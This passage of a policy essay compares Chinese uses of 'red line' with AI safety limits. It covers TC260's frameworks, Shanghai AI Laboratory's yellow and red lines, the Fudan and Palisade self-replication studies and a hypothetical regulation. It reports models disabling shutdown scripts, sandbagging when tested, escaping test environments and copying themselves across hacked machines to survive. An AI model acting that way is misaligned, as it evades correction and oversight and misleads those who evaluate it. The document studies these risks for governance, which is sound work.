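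Scrutiny is weaker than a ban, and the test leaves companies a lot of room to justify replacing workers. Suppose a bank replaces 200 call-centre staff with an AI system that gives customers the same answers as before. Jiang would want officials to scrutinise the change. But if the average wait also falls from twenty minutes to one, the bank can say it has improved the service, even though the same 200 people have lost their jobs.

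Ji says the other worry behind the advisers' calls was data security. A day after Jiang spoke, Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who took part in the 2024 Beijing dialogue, proposed clear red lines for AI applications, which would limit how AI is used.

In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), Xue divided AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole, and called loss of control the most concerning. Xue feared a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it would become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," Xue said. Xue did not call this a red line, but the warning resembles the Beijing statement's clause on self-improvement.

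Xue also said that China introduces laws quickly when a problem emerges, but acknowledged that careful lawmaking tends to lag behind the technology. This lag matters more for loss of control than for jobs, because a government can respond to layoffs after they begin, while a law against uncontrolled self-improvement has to exist beforehand.

### The content rules that companies already follow

The most familiar limits on Chinese AI companies concern their models' output. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also prohibit these services from producing content that incites subversion of state power, damages national unity or promotes terrorism, as well as other illegal material such as pornography. Research that a company does not offer to the public in China is exempt.

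Before launching a model in China, a company must file it (备案) with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. One of these is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. The GB/T prefix in its number means it is recommended rather than mandatory, but a company that needs to complete its filing has little reason to ignore it.

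The standard covers how developers filter and label their training data and how they test the finished model. Developers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 safety risks and update it at least once a month. Violations of core socialist values come first on the list of risks, and some of the others match international concerns.

Sample questions partly written by a body that helped draft the standard show how broad its political risks are. China Media Project reports that the samples treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". The group then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named none and described the government's efforts to protect traditional cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named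 some, but also promoted government-sponsored ones. This was a small test, but the sample questions would lead a developer to aim for answers like these.

Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Privacy, discrimination and effects on workers have played a smaller part. An employee who handles a company's filings may therefore take "red line" to mean, first of all, an answer that an AI system is forbidden to give.

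Complying with China's content rules does not show that a model stays within the red lines on the Beijing list. A developer can comply with a content rule by training its model to refuse a question, but a model that refuses to discuss copying itself may still be able to do it, and testing it with 2,000 questions about politics would not reveal this. The content rules also apply only when a company offers a service to the public, and an AI system could copy or improve itself earlier, during research, before the company has filed anything.

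Observers disagree about how much the political meaning dominates. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI safety that proposed a system for testing models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "strong similarity" with thinking abroad about catastrophic risks. China Media Project replied that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the content standards, so their pledge probably reflects an idea of safety that puts political security first. Those ten companies know the content rules well, but they may also have had other risks in mind, since the same company can test a model for forbidden opinions and for help with weapons.

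Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment argues that in 2026 Beijing shifted from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). If this shift continues, companies will have more reason to connect red lines to how AI agents behave.

### Bottom-line thinking and an AI Chernobyl

Chinese policymakers can also approach extreme risks through 底线思维 ("bottom-line thinking"), which means starting from the worst case, deciding what has to survive, and preparing for that case while working for a better one. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Party's central school for officials in Beijing, applies this method to AI and asks how to prevent an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl.

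According to Weng, the authorities normally control a risk in two stages. They watch a danger develop and decide whether to intervene, then choose measures suited to the expected harm. Weng proposes adding one stage before these and one after. Before a danger develops, the authorities should examine the AI system itself, because it is hard to trace the cause of an accident through software whose reasoning investigators cannot follow. After an accident, they should deal with effects that pass to later generations.

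Weng's proposals for prevention begin with a "safety threshold" (安全阈值), the last point in a system's development at which people can still control its risks. Weng rejects fixed thresholds because a cautious one holds back useful technology and any fixed one may stop giving protection when conditions change. Weng wants developers to keep adjusting the threshold, using data from the system itself, its surroundings and past incidents. They would have to justify each change to outside reviewers, show users the current safety level, and compensate them if an adjustment made the service worse.

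An adjustable threshold is hard to reconcile with a bottom line. Officials can measure China's farmland against the same 1.8 billion mu every year, but a developer could raise an AI threshold each time a new model came close to it. Outside review would prevent this only if the reviewers had the power to reject the increase.

For the worst cases, Weng wants designers to treat an AI system's escape from human control as a certain threat rather than an unlikely one. The aim is to draw "不可逾越的底线", a bottom line that nobody may cross, which is also how Chinese officials describe red lines. Weng suggests several measures:

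- Important AI systems should have a physical cut-off that works independently of their software.
- Models that can write code on their own should count as high-risk and undergo an audit every month.
- Owners of robots should pay a deposit in proportion to the most damage the robot could do.
- If one region detects an extreme risk, regulators should be able to freeze certain functions of similar systems worldwide until they have assessed them.
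- Developers should be liable for life for extreme harm that their systems cause.

The second measure quickly became outdated because nearly every leading model can now write code on its own, so a high-risk class that includes them all does not help a regulator choose which to examine. The worldwide freeze would need an authority that no international body has. Assuming that the worst will happen avoids arguments about probability, but a regulator with a limited budget still has to decide which disaster to prepare for first.

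Weng's ideas about backup systems are easier to put into practice. A city that runs its services with the newest AI would keep a simple offline version that can maintain water and electricity supply. Developers would also have to offer at least three technically different fallbacks for each point of risk, so that one flaw could not disable them all. These measures limit the damage from a failure without anyone having to identify exactly when a system becomes too dangerous.

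### From five risk levels to the 2026 framework

Weng's paper is an academic proposal. The nearest official equivalent is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, first published it in 2024 under the CAC's guidance and has updated it every September since.

Version 2.0, from 2025, introduced a way to grade risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it uses five levels, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A model that summarises film reviews for one office would get a low grade. The same model would get a much higher grade if a water company used it to control the pumps for a city of 10 million people.

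This differs from the Beijing statement, most of whose clauses concern what a system can do wherever people use it. It is closer to how planners grade land before drawing an ecological red line, since officials judge how serious a risk is before deciding how strict to be.

The framework calls for the regulators of individual industries to adapt the grades to their own fields. Ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. Sheehan and Singer note that version 2.0 is not binding but expect China to turn such guidance into standards and rules faster than the United States would. They point to the first version, which led within four months to a draft plan for technical standards. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025.

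Version 2.0 also covered some of the dangers on the scientists' list. It warned that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training. It addressed loss of control by suggesting "circuit breakers" that would let people stop a system in extreme situations, and by saying humans should keep the final decision.

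TC260 released the current version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development through "自我递归提升" (recursive self-improvement), and that people may become unable to predict or control where this leads. The framework also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score.

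The five principles in version 3.0 express the limit as a bottom line (底线), a term they use twice, and never use "red line" (红线). One principle calls on people to "严守安全底线" (strictly hold the safety bottom line), and another to ensure that AI "始终处于人类控制之下" (always remains under human control). The principles do not attach a number or a list of forbidden acts to the bottom line. It covers risks to the public's rights, national security and human survival, and the required response is to take measures "promptly".

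Under the same principles, promoting AI innovation is the "first priority" (第一要务). They also include a call for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks, which implies that TC260 does not think such norms exist yet. Alongside runaway models, the framework lists as a safety risk the use of export controls by "certain countries" to cut off the supply of chips and software. Listing this risk reflects the right to development, which China counts among its diplomatic red lines.

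A presenter on Chinese state television said that the new framework had "划出了红线" (drawn red lines) by specifying forbidden acts in downloading and using open-source models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a transcript of the programme. In the same programme, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained that the framework is guidance, which regulators can use to assess companies but cannot enforce as law. Asked about the red lines, Wen described a "dynamic balance" in which safeguards become stricter as the risk rises and looser as it falls, an approach with no single point that a company must never pass.

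The grades will also depend on tests that China is still developing. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published by the state radio website 央广网, reports that officials want to combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, told reporters that routine specialist testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Until these tests exist, regulators will have to rely heavily on companies' own reports.

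Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, told The Guardian that the Chinese government and Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had more common ground than people assume. They could still disagree about who should set limits on AI, even if they described similar dangers. That month Amodei had proposed slowing the most advanced AI worldwide, with China's cooperation, while continuing to support export controls that would help democracies stay ahead. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The News International.

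### Yellow lines before red ones

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, have gone further than TC260's principles by saying when work on a model should stop. Their 2025 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework uses "red line" in a sense already common among AI companies abroad. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) defines a red line as a threshold at which the risk is too high for a developer to continue scaling or deploying a system, and the developer must pause and work out how to make it safe.

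The framework adds a "yellow line", an earlier threshold that shows when a system is approaching the red one. The idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), whose title refers to a graph on which safety and capability rise together. Below the yellow line, a model needs only basic testing. Above it, the developer has to provide stronger evidence of safety and follow stricter procedures. The two lines create three zones, which Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report on the first tests, describes as follows:

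| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy it routinely and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

The colours recall those for property developers, but "strengthen safeguards" leaves much more to judgement than the rule for yellow developers, which capped debt growth at 10% a year. The choice in the red zone also leaves much more to judgement, because a company that suspends only deployment can go on training the model, and some of the dangers, such as uncontrolled self-improvement, could arise during training.

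Evaluators assess a model by considering the environment in which people deploy it, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. Suppose a model can break into a poorly protected server. Few people could misuse it if it runs on an isolated computer that only two researchers can use, but criminals could if anyone can download it. Considering these factors partly solves a problem with the Beijing statement, which bans certain abilities without specifying the conditions under which to test for them.

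The scheme therefore combines a ban with measured thresholds. The red line marks a level of risk that nobody should accept, and the yellow line is supposed to give developers time to act before they reach the red line. That time depends on the distance between the lines and on how fast AI improves. For example, evaluators might measure capability by the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, and set the yellow line at half the red-line level. If task length doubled every seven months, a pace that the laboratory's researchers cited in early 2026, developers would have seven months of warning. If it doubled every three and a half months, they would have three and a half.

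The 2025 tests covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Most of these are also on the Beijing list, and none is about political content, so at least some Chinese researchers use "red line" much as the international scientists do. All the recent models tested fell into the green and yellow zones, and none crossed a red line.

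Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated five of the seven areas in February 2026. They assessed 13 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro from the United States and Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 from China. Their summary describes the results area by area, without placing the models in zones as the 2025 summary did:

- **Cyberattacks:** Models quickly solved easy and moderately hard hacking exercises. They consistently failed at those that needed long planning or complex analysis of unfamiliar software, and they seldom recovered after a first mistake.
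- **Persuasion:** Newer reasoning models were much better than earlier ones at changing opinions. The researchers' training method reduced these shifts by up to 62%.
- **Deception:** When flawed examples made up only 1% to 5% of a model's training data, the model also became dishonest on unrelated subjects.
- **Uncontrolled AI research:** Agents that built up their own memories and tools picked up unsafe habits, and instructions to behave safely gave only superficial protection.
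- **Self-replication:** The researchers added a test in which the model faces repeated threats of termination, and they identified dangerous failures as models tried to survive and spread.

These findings are mixed, and the one on cyberattacks was reassuring only briefly. By September, TC260 reported in its new framework that advanced models had repeatedly carried out multi-step attacks in simulations without help, and had escaped the limits of their test environments. The laboratory had stopped adding models at the end of January, so its results did not cover later ones. To use the yellow line as a warning, a developer would have to repeat the tests for every major model, and perhaps during training.

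A model could also stay below a threshold by hiding its capabilities, which TC260 reports some models have done. The laboratory checks for this behaviour, which researchers call sandbagging, but a capable model might recognise those checks too.

Shanghai AI Laboratory can test American and Chinese models, but it cannot order OpenAI, Alibaba or any other company to suspend one. If a model entered the red zone, its developer would decide whether to suspend it.

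## One AI red line read as a ban and as an administrative limit

Leaving a developer to decide whether to suspend its own model is unusual, as a comparison of five kinds of red line shows:

| | Farmland quota | Ecological zone | Property debt ratio | Diplomatic warning | AI ban (Beijing statement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What does it limit?** | Loss of total farmland | Activity in a mapped area | Developers' borrowing | An act by another state | What AI systems do or can do |
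| **Who draws it?** | Central authorities | Provinces, with State Council approval | Central bank and housing ministry | The state that makes the threat | Scientists without legal authority |
| **Whom does it bind?** | Local governments | Anyone who builds or extracts resources there | Large developers | The rival state | Developers, if governments adopt it |
| **What exceptions?** | Building, if equal land replaces the loss | Listed activities and major national projects | Merger loans, reportedly, from late 2021 | Whatever the issuer overlooks | Copying with human approval and help |
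| **How would anyone detect a breach?** | Satellites and surveys | Satellites and inspectors | Company accounts | The issuer judges | Tests that nobody has agreed on |
| **What follows?** | Orders to replace land, discipline for officials | Fines and restoration | Less new debt | Retaliation, if the issuer chooses | No set penalty |

In the first four cases, a government can declare a breach and respond to it, but nobody has that role for the AI ban. This matters for the rule that no AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval and assistance, because researchers have already announced that AI systems crossed it.

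### The Fudan University studies

The announcement came in December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two AI agents at Fudan University in Shanghai, one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In each of ten trials per agent, they told the agent to replicate itself and then did not intervene. They counted a trial as a success if a second agent with the same functions was running separately from the first. The Llama agent succeeded in five trials and the Qwen agent in nine. Neither agent refused the instruction in any trial.

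The team then tested 32 systems and reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that 11 of them made at least one working copy in ten trials, although parts of the paper give the number as nine. The best systems succeeded in seven of the ten trials, and one model small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded in three. More capable models generally did better, with a correlation of about 0.69 between general ability and success at replication.

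Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. Nine successes are compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. A system that could replicate a quarter of the time would still fail all ten trials about 6% of the time, so some of the systems that never succeeded may also have been able to replicate.

### What counts as replication

The Fudan definition covers copying to a device that the system can already access. Pan and colleagues treated obtaining a computer as a separate skill and gave the agents what they needed to use one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by contrast, describes self-replication as models making copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". None of the 20 main trials in the first Fudan study would count under that description, because the researchers told the system to replicate each time.

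The second study included one trial without such an order. The researchers asked an agent to keep a system running through an upgrade that would permanently shut down the old version, and the agent copied itself to another machine. This is closer to what people fear, though telling an agent to keep a system running nearly suggests making a copy.

Critics also pointed out that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. The comparison holds for copying, but an ordinary virus follows fixed steps, whereas the Fudan agents made their own plans and changed them when something went wrong.

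In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence that AI can replicate autonomously as "speculative", their lowest grade. They found the second Fudan study weakly persuasive, but a British study of separate replication skills suggested the opposite. Neither study showed a system getting resources, avoiding detection and continuing to spread without help. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the strongest later result.

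### Later results

The UK AI Security Institute measured steady progress on simplified versions of the skills involved. On 11 sets of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no sign of a model trying spontaneously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that models in laboratories showed rudimentary loss-of-control abilities but usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

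But whether a replication attempt is spontaneous depends on what counts as an instruction. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents ordinary jobs, such as keeping an online service running under heavy load, without mentioning replication. More than half of the models tested tried to replicate under such pressure, according to a summary by researchers at Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation.

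Palisade then addressed the main objection to the Fudan work by making agents break into the second computer themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one small Qwen model made a working copy of itself in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. In a separate run, a chain of copies spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. Each target computer had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, so the success rates are weak evidence of how agents would perform against well-protected networks.

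Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported on what was described as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. Fudan's researchers had also claimed a first 17 months earlier. Both claims can be true because the two teams set different tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 81%, up from 6% for the version released nine months earlier. But Opus could not copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, so it installed a Qwen model instead. If Qwen was weaker than Opus, installing it may fall outside the Beijing clause, which covers only exact copies and systems of at least similar ability.

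*AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (Reuters, October 2026) reported that models with under 30 billion parameters could replicate but struggled to complete the whole process. The small Qwen model that Palisade tested was also under that size, so the difficulty of the task probably explains much of the difference. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considered the threat less novel than it seemed.

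### Already in breach

If the Beijing clause is read as a ban on capability, a system that copied itself even once in ten trials breached it, so at least nine of Fudan's systems were in breach. The researchers think models may have had the ability as early as June 2024, three months after the scientists wrote the rule, in which case the breach went unnoticed for about half a year.

The clause bans copying without human "approval and assistance", so a defender of the developers could reply that the Fudan team had supplied both. The approval argument is weak, because an agent that can copy itself when told to can also do so without approval. The assistance argument is stronger for the Fudan trials, where people had provided access to a computer. It is much weaker for Palisade's, although people did set up the vulnerable targets.

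Whether a red line bans an ability or a behaviour also affects how refusals should be counted. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 attempts it did not refuse (33%), or 12 of all 82 attempts (15%) if refusals count as failures. A regulator enforcing a ban on the ability should use the higher figure, because someone might find a way around the refusals. Under a ban on the behaviour, the refusals are evidence that the model often complied with the ban.

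### Nobody to certify it

Under an administrative limit, the Fudan papers would only have opened a case, as a satellite image does in an ecological zone. An official body would then have had to repeat the tests, certify the result, set a deadline for correction and penalise somebody if the problem was not corrected in time.

It is unclear who that would have been. Meta and Alibaba trained the models, but the Fudan team built the agents around them and ran them on its own computers. When a company dumped spoil on farmland in Xinzhou, officials could fine it and order it to restore the field. But neither Meta nor Alibaba could have retrieved every copy of its model, because both had published the weights for anyone to download.

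Mostly more research and appeals followed. Pan and colleagues called for international collaboration and, in 2025, for regulations to control self-replicating AI. Nothing required Meta or Alibaba to withdraw a model, and Alibaba kept publishing new ones. In Palisade's tests, one Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters never made a working copy of itself, but its successor of the same size did so in 13% of the attempts it did not refuse.

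Two leading companies meanwhile loosened their own rules on autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

The companies may have had good reasons for these changes. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites research arguing that a system's objectives, persistence and network access matter far more than whether it can copy itself. Still, the companies removed these limits from their rules while models were getting better at copying themselves. They could change their thresholds on their own, whereas a Chinese province needs the State Council's approval to redraw its ecological line.

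### The rule in administrative form

The redraft below is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

| Part of the rule | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Test | Before release, a licensed laboratory gives the model 100 attempts on a sealed network, without access to a second machine. An attempt succeeds if a working AI agent ends up running there independently. The laboratory repeats any attempt that the model refuses. |
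| Red line | 5 successes in 100 attempts |
| Warning level | 1 success, or 10 attempts that fail only at the last stage |
| Named party | The company that trained the model |
| Responsible body | The national AI regulator, which certifies the result within 14 days |
| At the warning level | Monthly tests and no publication of the weights |
| At the red line | No use outside sealed machines, and 60 days to correct the model and pass a new test. After that, a fine of 2% of annual turnover and no new training runs. |
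| Exception | Research on sealed machines that the regulator has approved in advance |

The warning level works like the Shanghai framework's yellow line. It depends on dividing replication into stages, which researchers have begun to do. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* uses four milestones, and the *SOCK* benchmark (2025) sorts models into levels of replication and persistence.

The wording settles some of the disputes. Fudan's results would not count, because its agents already had access to a target. Opus 4.6's results would count, because the test covers any working agent, not just a copy of the original. If the small Qwen model kept its 33% success rate on the laboratory's network, Alibaba would have to correct the model before release. The test has to come before release because the 60-day deadline would be of little use once people had downloaded the weights.

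Uuk and colleagues warn that even responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. A test on the open internet would be more convincing than one on a sealed network, but it could release the system the rule is meant to contain. A model that passes in the laboratory might therefore still show a dangerous ability elsewhere.

### Thresholds and untested bans

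The redraft gives developers a reason to aim for four successes. A company could train a model to do badly on the official test without making it safer, much as property firms moved debt out of their accounts. It could also rely on luck, since a model with a true success rate of 7% would score below five in about one test in six. If the company could take the test three times and submit the lowest score, its chance of passing would rise to about 41%, so the regulator would have to count only the first result.

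An AI agent that succeeds in only 4 of every 100 attempts to copy itself could still be dangerous. If each copy makes 25 attempts, it produces one new copy on average (25 × 0.04 = 1). With more than 25 attempts, each generation of copies tends to be larger than the last. This is not a forecast, because it assumes that nobody shuts the copies down and that new targets are as easy as the old ones. But it shows that a low success rate per attempt does not limit total harm the way a cap on new debt limits borrowing.

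The numerical threshold is also hard to choose. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Smokey this is not Nam or already over the red line* argues that AI improves gradually and unevenly, and that there is a very large gap between doing well on benchmarks and posing an existential risk. A regulator that sets the threshold early will restrict many harmless models, but waiting for clear danger may mean acting too late.

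A bare ban avoids suggesting that four successes are acceptable, but it doesn't require anyone to look for the first one. IDAIS put the burden of proof on developers, but without an agreed test, a developer can choose an easy one and a critic can choose one that almost any capable agent would fail. The Fudan researchers could say the line had been crossed and other evaluators could doubt it, and there was no procedure for deciding between them. If this happens repeatedly, people may stop taking such announcements seriously.

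A government could combine the two forms by keeping the ban as the legal duty and using the threshold only to decide when the regulator must act. A company that scored four would then avoid the automatic penalty but still be forbidden to let its model copy itself. The regulator would need the power to intervene below the threshold, and companies would probably complain that they could not predict when it would.

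### Why there is no compensation rule

A new field can replace a lost one of equal quality. But if a self-copying agent escapes, its developer cannot undo the escape by deleting an identical agent in its own data centre, paying for safety research or withdrawing a different product.

Partial success also helps less here than with farmland. Restoring 999 of 1,000 mu repairs nearly all the loss, but if the authorities delete 999 of 1,000 escaped copies, the last one may be able to start again. Air and colleagues point out that stopping such an agent means disabling every copy. Uuk and colleagues add that the worst incidents may be impossible to detect, trace or recover from. In that case, nobody could work out what an equivalent would be.

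A developer whose agent took over a hospital's computers could still owe the hospital money. That money would compensate for damage, whereas the farmland rule lets a builder cause a loss if the builder replaces it. Inside a sealed laboratory, staff can wipe the machines and nothing is lost. The redraft therefore allows time for correction before release, but doesn't let a developer offset a copy that has escaped.

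## How the shared term worked in joint statements

The rule on self-copying that Fudan's researchers tested comes from the second of five IDAIS statements, which came out of a meeting in Beijing. The first statement, from five months earlier in October 2023, already used "red lines", so the term did not originate in Beijing. The wording of the statements, reactions to them and later agreements between governments give some evidence of whether the term's familiarity in China helped or caused confusion.

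### Five statements in two languages

The scientists used the term at four meetings in a row and dropped it at the fifth. Its role changed each time:

| Meeting | What "red line" refers to | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire, October 2023 | Limits that somebody still has to define | Shutdown of any system that crosses one, and all its copies |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five listed limits | Registration, audits and conditions on market access |
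| Venice, September 2024 | Limits such as the Beijing five, with warning thresholds below them | Proof of safety to national regulators |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | "Global verifiable" limits on what AI does | An international body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | Not used; the statement has capability thresholds | Testing before release, and delay if necessary |

The Oxfordshire statement does not name any red lines. It specifies only that a model must be shut down if it crosses one, which governments would need the means to do. The statement uses a separate "capability threshold" to decide which models developers must register, so a government would learn about a model once it passed that threshold.

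The Chinese version uses 红线 in the same places but is stricter in what it requires of developers. The English version published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI says developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines. The Chinese says they "must" (必须) prove this "to obtain regulators' approval" (以获得监管机构的批准). It uses 规定, a verb that often means laying down a rule, where the English has "defining" red lines. It also warns that AI "will" (将) threaten human existence, where the English says "may". A developer who read only the Chinese would expect a licensing system, while the English doesn't specify what regulators must do once they are satisfied.

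The signatories may not have seen much difference. In the English press release, Stuart Russell said that developers who could not show their approach was safe could not build or deploy their systems, a rule that also amounts to a licensing requirement.

Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang Ya-Qin headed, published both versions and labelled the English one the original (英文原文). It did the same for Venice and London, and called the Chinese versions official translations. So 红线 in the Oxfordshire and Venice statements translates an English phrase. Chinese participants helped produce the English text, so they could still have suggested that phrase.

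The Beijing statement uses "red line" a dozen times, counting the title. It presents red lines as "an international coordination mechanism", which is a larger role than triggering a shutdown. The Chinese sentence that IDAIS displays from the statement's introduction translates "coordination" as 合作 (cooperation), although the Oxfordshire translation had used 协调 (coordination). The difference could matter to rival governments, which can coordinate by each obeying the same rule, while cooperation suggests working together.

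The Venice meeting focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to IT-Online. Tsinghua AIR published the resulting statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The statement requires developers to show that their systems will not cross lines "such as those defined" in Beijing. According to its next sentence, scientists need more consensus on risks and red lines, so "defined" was too strong a word for the Beijing list.

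Participants in Venice also proposed early-warning thresholds (预警阈值), levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. The yellow line in Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework serves much the same purpose, and two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement.

The English and Chinese versions of the Venice statement agree on red lines but differ on related technical terms. A "safety case" is a quantified argument that a system is safe, and the translators rendered it as 论证 (argument), 安全案例 (safety case) and 安全报告 (safety report). They rendered "tripwires" as both 预警触发点 (warning triggers) and 预警机制 (warning mechanism). The English summary also calls for a safety case "prior to deploying" a powerful model, while the Chinese summary leaves out the timing. Taken alone, the Chinese sentence would let a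 developer submit the safety case after release, although both versions later call for audits before deployment.

In Shanghai, scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The call for verifiable red lines addresses a problem exposed by the Fudan studies, whose researchers had announced a breach when no agreed test existed. Xudong Pan, the first author of the earlier Fudan study, signed the Shanghai statement, so a connection between the studies and the statement is plausible, though the organisers do not mention one.

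The London statement is about people who misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and neither version contains "red line" or 红线. The statement instead recommends that governments and developers agree on thresholds (阈值) for hacking ability that trigger testing and delay a model's release, and fix them in a "legal compact" (法律契约). The delays need not be permanent, so these thresholds work more like warning levels than bans. The change of subject may explain why the term disappeared, since much of the statement is about defences such as modernising old software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

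The London versions define "non-state actor" differently. In English, the term covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. In Chinese, it means actors without government authorisation. If an intelligence agency secretly hired a private hacking firm, the English definition would probably cover the firm, because it is not part of a government, but the Chinese definition would exclude it, because a government authorised the work.

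In the closing passages, the English refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" and the Chinese to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which is probably a translation error. The translators had more trouble with numbers and technical terms than with "red line", which they translated as 红线 throughout the Oxfordshire and Venice statements.

### Did familiarity help?

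Chinese officials already understood a red line to be a serious limit. Premier Li Qiang had used the term about AI in Davos two months before the Beijing meeting, and the meeting's organisers reported that senior officials there "expressed enthusiasm". Both facts are consistent with the idea that a familiar term made the proposal easier to accept.

But *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* attributes the enthusiasm to the statement as a whole and does not discuss the term "red lines". The founders have not said in the organisers' press releases that they chose the term with Chinese readers in mind. Bengio spoke there about the need for leading AI countries to collaborate, Yao about working as a global community, and Zhang about investment in safety research.

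The signatories' standing is a simpler explanation for the warm reception. They included the Turing Award winner Yao, the government adviser Xue Lan, and Fu Ying, who directed Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the meeting, also signed, as did the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. Officials would probably have listened politely to this group even if its statement had used the term "prohibited capabilities" instead of "red lines".

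English speakers also already knew the term, partly from Obama's warning to Syria. After the Beijing meeting, it spread among organisations with no experience of Chinese land quotas. The World Economic Forum compared its own behavioural red lines to the Beijing statement in March 2025, and a French centre and The Future Society made the term central to the Global Call later that year. If habits from Chinese administration were the main reason for the term's success, it should have been less successful outside China.

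Later official use in China is weak evidence too. TC260's 2026 framework sets a bottom line (底线) for the worst risks and never mentions a red line. According to the Chinese translation of *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), an essay by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, Xi called on countries at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 to "筑牢安全底线" (firmly build the safety bottom line). The English original omits that phrase from its account of the speech and mentions a "bottom line" only when describing the conference chair's statement. Chinese officials know both terms but seem to prefer 底线 for catastrophic AI risk.

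*“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (Gu, 2025), a Chinese news report on the Shanghai meeting for the website Huanqiu, also does not use the word 红线. It describes the Beijing statement as a call to put a "紧箍咒" on AI, an image from the novel *Journey to the West*, in which a monk recites a spell to tighten a band around the Monkey King's head. This is only one article, but it shows that a Chinese journalist could explain a statement about red lines without using the term.

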